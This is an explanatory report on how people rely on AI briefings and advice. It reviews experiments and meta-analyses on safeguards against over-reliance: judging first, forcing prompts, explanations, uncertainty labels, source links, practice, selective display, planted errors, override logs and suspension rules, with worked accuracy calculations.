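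Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one team's experiments, which used the same design for two tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, better than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a system.

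Comparing assisted people with whichever does better, unaided people or software alone, is a little harsh, because luck helps determine which of the two scores higher in a given experiment. For an office that is not allowed to let software decide alone, the gain over unaided people is a more useful result than this comparison.

Newer systems have not changed the pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss in its studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI, found one across 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (by 0.35). Only 171 of those results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked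 only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

### What a safeguard costs when the system is right

Most safeguards aim to make people reject more wrong briefings, but they tend to make people reject more correct ones too. For example, a safeguard might raise *c*, the share of wrong briefings that a person rejects, from 0.20 to 0.50, and lower *k*, the share of correct briefings that she accepts, from 0.98 to 0.90. The earlier worked example shows when the benefit of such a change outweighs the harm.

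| Out of 1,000 decisions | *a* = 0.75, no safeguard | *a* = 0.75, safeguard | *a* = 0.90, no safeguard | *a* = 0.90, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct briefings accepted | 735 | 675 | 882 | 810 |
| Wrong briefings rejected | 50 | 125 | 20 | 50 |
| Right decisions | 785 | 800 | 902 | 860 |

With the weaker system, her accuracy rises from 0.785 to 0.80, the same as she would achieve with no briefing. With the better system, it falls from 0.902 to 0.86, because she could mistakenly reject any of the 900 correct briefings and there are only 100 wrong ones to catch.

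The safeguard gains 0.30(1 − *a*) and loses 0.08*a*, so it breaks even when the system is right about 79% of the time. In general, for each percentage point by which a safeguard lowers *k*, it has to raise *c* by three points to break even if the system is right 75% of the time, and by nine points if it is right 90% of the time.

An organisation might still want this safeguard with the better system. It cuts the wrong briefings she accepts from 80 to 50 but raises the correct ones she rejects from 18 to 90. This is worthwhile if accepting a wrong briefing does more than 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. A commander choosing targets could easily think it does, since staff can look again at a site they have spared, but a clinic whose patients need treatment today might not.

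### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who record their own answer before reading a briefing can compare the two. The medical trials did not isolate this effect, but *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) did, by varying only when 19 veterinary radiologists saw the AI's output. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Some saw the AI's output from the start, while the others saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise.

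On findings that radiologists seldom disagree about, those who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. The study had so few radiologists that the 4-point gain could be due to chance. If both differences are real, judging first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong about 6% of the time across all findings.

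The radiologists who judged first took no longer, but the AI's advice had little effect on them. They changed their minds on only about 5% of the findings where they and the AI disagreed. They also said they would ask a colleague less often when they disagreed with the AI. People seem to defend an answer once they have committed to it, so this safeguard weakens the influence of good systems as well as bad ones.

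*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with an AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone.

The safeguard suits scores and recommendations much better than long summaries. A caseworker can't form her own view of an interview without reading the transcript, and once she has read it she hardly needs the summary.

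### Prompts that force thought

Psychologists call a device that interrupts quick acceptance a cognitive forcing function. In the best-known test, Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds.

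| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing devices clearly reduced over-reliance, but participants with them still did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that participants also used correct advice less. By the accuracy formula, the share of correct advice that led to a right answer fell from about 72% to 67%.

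Participants found the system more complex with the devices. They also tended to like and trust the AI more when they did badly on the questions it got wrong. An employer who chooses the design that staff say they prefer could therefore pick the one that misleads them most.

Later tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing devices failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The devices were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need them most.

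*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) comes closest to testing a written briefing. Its 214 participants reviewed five texts that GPT-4o had drafted, including a news summary and a tidied set of council minutes, along with the plan the model had followed for each. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, some participants had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to imagine that a step had failed, some did both, and the rest only clicked "Proceed".

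None of the prompts significantly reduced how often people accepted a flawed draft, compared with the simple button. The prompt asking about assumptions had the best raw results but the worst results after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks. The adjusted odds of accurate feedback were less than half those with no prompt. People interviewed about this prompt said it helped them understand the drafts, but a result that reverses like this doesn't justify adding the prompt to a caseworker's screen.

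### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help decision-makers notice when the system's reasoning is bad, but in practice they often persuade people to accept its answer. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more willing to accept advice whether or not it was correct. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

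*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time and drew on both photographs and technical specifications. The plainest display showed only the AI's overall advice. The fullest display also showed what the AI had concluded from each source separately, along with an explanation in words.

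| | Overall advice only | Separate assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The fuller display improved accuracy by 5 percentage points, but only because people agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right. Following all of the AI's advice would have given 75% accuracy, higher than either group achieved. The same display would have made decisions worse if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time.

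Explanations accounted for part of the improvement and did not measurably reduce the rejection of wrong advice. Showing separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications did reduce it. When people saw that the two assessments agreed, they rejected only 25% of wrong advice, down from 37.5%, although Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When people saw the assessments disagree, their behaviour hardly changed. A commander could be similarly reassured by a matching target label, ranking and summary, although all three may rest on one outdated record.

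*AI Watchdog* reports that, in five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues with 731 people in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. For example, following a marked route through a maze is much quicker than finding one. By this standard, a paragraph on why an applicant's account seems inconsistent is a poor explanation, because the caseworker must read the transcript to check it. A good explanation would quote the two conflicting sentences and give their page numbers.

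Even an explanation that people can take in quickly may not protect them from bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased advice, which made their diagnoses less accurate, and *AI Consilium* notes that pictures showing what the model had relied on did not remove the harm. AutoAnalysis is more favourable to explanations, finding that people gained more from generative AI in studies where it explained itself. But those studies differed in many other ways, and people could also have gained more because they agreed more often with good systems, as happened with the cars.

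### Stated uncertainty

If a system accurately reports how likely each briefing is to be right, the decision-maker can save her effort for the doubtful ones. The strongest supporting result is the 7.6-point improvement among physicians who saw accuracy ratings for each of ChatGPT's recommendations. But the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant overall effect from showing the AI's confidence. In the experiment with meals, participants did no better when the screen also showed how confident an unsure AI was.

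Warnings in an LLM's answer may just make people more sceptical of all its advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gave 400 people logic puzzles and estimation tasks to answer alone and then again after seeing an LLM's advice. The researchers compared a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that left the answer implicit. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally didn't improve people's ability to accept the right advice and reject the rest. In some settings, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an LLM that expressed uncertainty in the first person, with phrases like "I'm not sure".

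A confidence figure also doesn't account for missing information that the system hasn't detected. The military record that listed the school in Minab as a base could have supported a label with a very high confidence figure.

### Links to sources and provenance labels

Linking each statement in a summary to the passage behind it makes the statement easier to check, which is the condition Vasconcelos and colleagues identified for reducing overreliance. Kim and colleagues tested a similar safeguard in 2025 with 308 people, who relied less on incorrect LLM answers when the answers came with sources. Links are therefore one of the more promising safeguards, and they are easy to add. The asylum summaries in the Home Office's pilot did not include them.

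Links only help readers who open them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites experiments in which people with AI access checked facts less on medical questions, and in which people using an LLM to search tended to accept its first answer. Links also cannot show what a summary left out. Software might expose omissions by colouring the parts of the transcript that the summary used, so that a caseworker could skim the rest. But it might also colour a passage whose meaning the summary had changed, and she could then miss the error.

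A provenance label states where a piece of text came from, for example that Copilot wrote it. It mainly lets readers trace a claim and know what kind of check it needs, which nobody in the Birmingham safety group could do. The label has to stay with the text when it is copied into a new document. A system can ensure this for text inside it, but not for a sentence that an officer retypes.

Labels may not make people more careful, however. Players in Klingbeil and colleagues' study were more persuaded by encouragement when it was labeled as coming from AI, and the West Point cadets relied on an uninformative label about testing. An "AI-generated" label could therefore lead people who think well of AI to rely more on a briefing. A label saying "Nobody has checked this against the source" would be more useful, if it is true.

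### Evidence for both answers

A briefing could set out the evidence for and against each option without making a recommendation, so that the reader has nothing to copy and must weigh the evidence herself. Adam and colleagues' comparison of instructions and descriptions gives this idea some support, although people may just have ignored the descriptions.

Direct tests of showing people the case for more than one answer have found little benefit. *Confirmation bias* tested giving people arguments for both possible answers and reports no overall gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a simpler version, showing people the model's two best answers instead of one on 122 questions where the model was unsure. Compared with having no help, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had got right. It rose by 5.3 points on the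 76 the model had got wrong, which could be chance.

That is still a respectable result, because people did better on some questions and not detectably worse on the others. But the gain came mostly from recognising good suggestions, not from catching bad ones. Presenting both sides may also mislead a hurried reader in a way these tests do not measure, because a model that must argue for a very weak option will still produce fluent reasons, which can make the case look closer than it is. The reader also depends on the model to select the evidence, so a diagnosis the model has overlooked will be missing from both sides.

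### Practice with the system's errors

People can learn how much to trust a system if they see its answers alongside the correct ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the right answer after each round adjusted their reliance on an LLM to match its accuracy within a few rounds. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence that people and AI together perform better in studies that give such feedback.

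Many decision-makers, such as asylum caseworkers and loan officers, seldom learn whether they decided correctly. Employers can instead have them practise before the job starts, using old cases with known answers. Estévez Almenzar (2025), in *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*, did this for face matching and for predicting whether prisoners would reoffend. A short introduction to how the system performed helped participants judge how far to trust it and reduced their reliance on poor systems. The participants were not professionals, but the tasks were realistic and the training needed few resources.

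Practice on a system's own errors seems more promising than general lessons about AI. The physicians in Pakistan still missed errors after a 20-hour course, and the cadets' good results may have come more from their skill at recognising aircraft than from what they had learned about AI. A caseworker who has seen ten real summaries in which the tool left out an arrest would know what it tends to omit. She would need to practise again after each model update, since the new version could make different mistakes. She might also watch so closely for the errors she practised on that she misses others.

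### Showing a briefing only where it helps

An organisation can use selective display, which means withholding the briefings most likely to mislead people instead of trying to change how people respond to them. For each kind of case, the organisation estimates the expected loss from the person's decisions with and without the briefing, weighting each mistake by the harm it does. It shows the briefing only if doing so lowers the expected loss.

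If all mistakes count equally, the rule is to show a briefing when

*ak* + (1 − *a*)*c* > *h*,

where *h* is the person's accuracy alone. With the original figures of *k* = 0.98, *c* = 0.20 and *h* = 0.80, that means showing it when the system is right more than about 77% of the time. A system that is right 75% of the time overall fails this test, but its accuracy probably varies. Suppose that half of the cases are routine and it gets 95% of them right, while the other half are unusual and it gets 55% right.

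| Share of right decisions | Routine cases | Unusual cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Briefing in every case | 94.1% | 62.9% | 78.5% |
| Briefing in routine cases only | 94.1% | 80% | 87.1% |
| System decides routine cases, person the rest | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

Selective display turns a harmful system into a useful one without making the person any better at catching its errors. Even if she stopped checking and *c* fell to zero, she would still be right in 93.1% of routine cases. Selective display helps far more than the safeguard in the previous example, but it depends on knowing which cases are routine.

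The last row of the table covers a related method, learning to defer, in which the system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published an influential way to train such a system in 2020. The model can choose any of the usual answers or an extra one, "defer". Training penalizes it for its own mistake if it answers and for the expert's mistake if it defers, so it learns to concentrate on the cases people find hard and leave them the ones they do well. An ordinary confidence threshold doesn't do this, because it passes on every case where the model's confidence is low, even if people would do worse.

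In this example, letting the system decide routine cases adds less than half a percentage point of accuracy compared with showing the person its advice. Where the law requires or the public wants a human decision in every case, selective display provides one with very little loss of accuracy. Learning to defer would save far more staff time, but it would fully automate decisions on routine cases, which has legal consequences under Article 22 of the GDPR.

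Selective display also needs more data than learning to defer. For both, an organisation needs past cases with the correct answer and the decision an expert made without help, but for selective display it must also know how people decide when they see the briefing. The best way to find out is to hide the briefing in a random share of cases, as the Dane County court did. Ben-Michael and colleagues' advice on when to show the score there is a selective display rule, though they expected only a small gain from it.

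Correct answers are the hardest part to get, especially for groups with few past cases. The loan officer's lender has hardly any data on gig workers, so it can't estimate how often the label is wrong for them. A cautious lender would hide the label when it lacks the data to justify showing it. Staff would then need more time for unusual cases, and they would have to know that a missing label means the system is unreliable for that applicant, not that the applicant is fine.

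Dividing the task can also help within a single case. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer showed no sign of the imbalance between right and wrong suggestions. AutoAnalysis likewise found better results where people and AI handled separate sub-tasks. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the work in advance, so researchers have studied this option much less than explanations, arguably without good reason.

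### Time and incentives

Researchers have tested organisational safeguards, such as smaller caseloads, much less than screen designs, probably because screens are easier to change for an experiment.

The evidence for limiting caseloads is mostly indirect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology experts moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's. On average they moved about halfway, and they moved further under time pressure. Caseworkers with more time would probably also reject more wrong briefings, but no trial appears to have randomly assigned lower caseloads and measured the effect. Staff might spend the extra time reading the source documents or polishing their letters. Halving the number of cases per person would also mean hiring twice as many people or making applicants wait longer.

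Rewards also affect how people use AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) let participants decline to answer. With no money at stake, they declined 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When accuracy affected their pay, participants with advice still declined only 7% of the time, but they became more willing to override the AI and their accuracy improved. Most offices reward speed, which is easier to measure. To reward accuracy, a manager needs some cases with known answers, which planted errors can provide.

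### Planted errors

An organisation can add briefings it knows are wrong to a reviewer's ordinary work and record whether she rejects them. Airports have done something similar for years, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and tells the screener whether she noticed them. Planting wrong briefings is the most direct way to measure *c* on the job, and it might also raise *c*, because a reviewer who knows that some errors are deliberate has a reason to keep looking.

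Testing a team takes a modest number of planted errors. If the team rejects 20 of 100, its true rejection rate is probably between about 12% and 28%. That range is too wide to rank individuals but narrow enough to show that the team catches few mistakes. Adding 100 cases to a workload of 5,000 would take 2% of the team's time.

Planting errors carries risks. Someone must intercept each error before it affects a real person, which is easy with closed cases, but in a hospital a missed error could harm a patient. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones. If they are too obvious, the measured *c* will be too high, and managers will feel safer than they should. If planted errors make reviewers suspicious of everything, *k* falls, so the organisation also needs to track how often reviewers reject correct briefings.

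In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after long exposure to a system. He reports from his own research that people increasingly relied on systems that gave direct answers, and then had trouble noticing even obvious errors. That is a good reason to repeat the test every few months, since reviewers may do well in the first week and badly a year later. It is still an open question whether planted errors improve the decisions people make with AI briefings or only measure them.

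### Logs, audits and the power to suspend

An override log records what the system recommended and what the person decided. It is easy to keep and makes many other checks possible, but the number of overrides alone doesn't show whether the person is catching errors. In the original example with *a* = 0.90, the person overrides 20 wrong briefings and 18 correct ones out of 1,000. Someone who overrode 38 correct briefings and no wrong ones would have the same total. To tell these cases apart, an auditor must work out the right answer for the overrides and for a random sample of the acceptances.

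The log should also record the person's first opinion, if she forms one, and whether she opened the source documents. To avoid discouraging overrides, the organisation could ask for written reasons in a random sample of all cases, though this would require some extra writing. No experiment seems to have tested whether such a log improves people's decisions. At Penda, clinicians resolved more alerts once they saw their own rates, which suggests that feedback from a log can change behaviour. However, Penda's measure was agreement with the tool.

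Audits across matched cases have detected bias that neither a reviewer nor a log can show. Rickman's gender-swap test is the best example, and Albright's comparison of judges' overrides applies the same idea to people. Swapping details in a record takes little besides computing time, so a council could repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model. Nobody has shown how much these audits improve care decisions, which depends on whether anyone fixes or withdraws a system that fails.

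Someone must have the power to suspend a tool when checks show that it is failing. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to do so, but an official who has promised savings from a tool will find reasons to wait. An organisation can make delay harder by setting the threshold for suspension in advance. Suppose that 9% of summaries were unfit in the pilot and that specialists now check a random 200 every few months. If the failure rate had not changed, a rule to suspend the tool at 27 or more failures would be triggered by chance in about 2 samples in 100. The same rule would miss a doubling of the failure rate in about 4 samples in 100.

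Home Office specialists confirmed 30 failures in their sample of live asylum summaries, which would have triggered this rule. The live test differs from the pilot's, so comparing their results might be unfair to the tool. Such a rule is also useful because it requires a department to settle on one test before launch.

Suspending the tool can also cause a backlog, because staff who have stopped reading full files may be slow at it, and delays can seriously harm the people whose cases are waiting. An office could prepare by working without the tool one day a month, which would also show whether its staff can still manage without it. There appear to be no controlled tests of either this drill or the suspension rule, although an organisation with many offices could try both in half of them.
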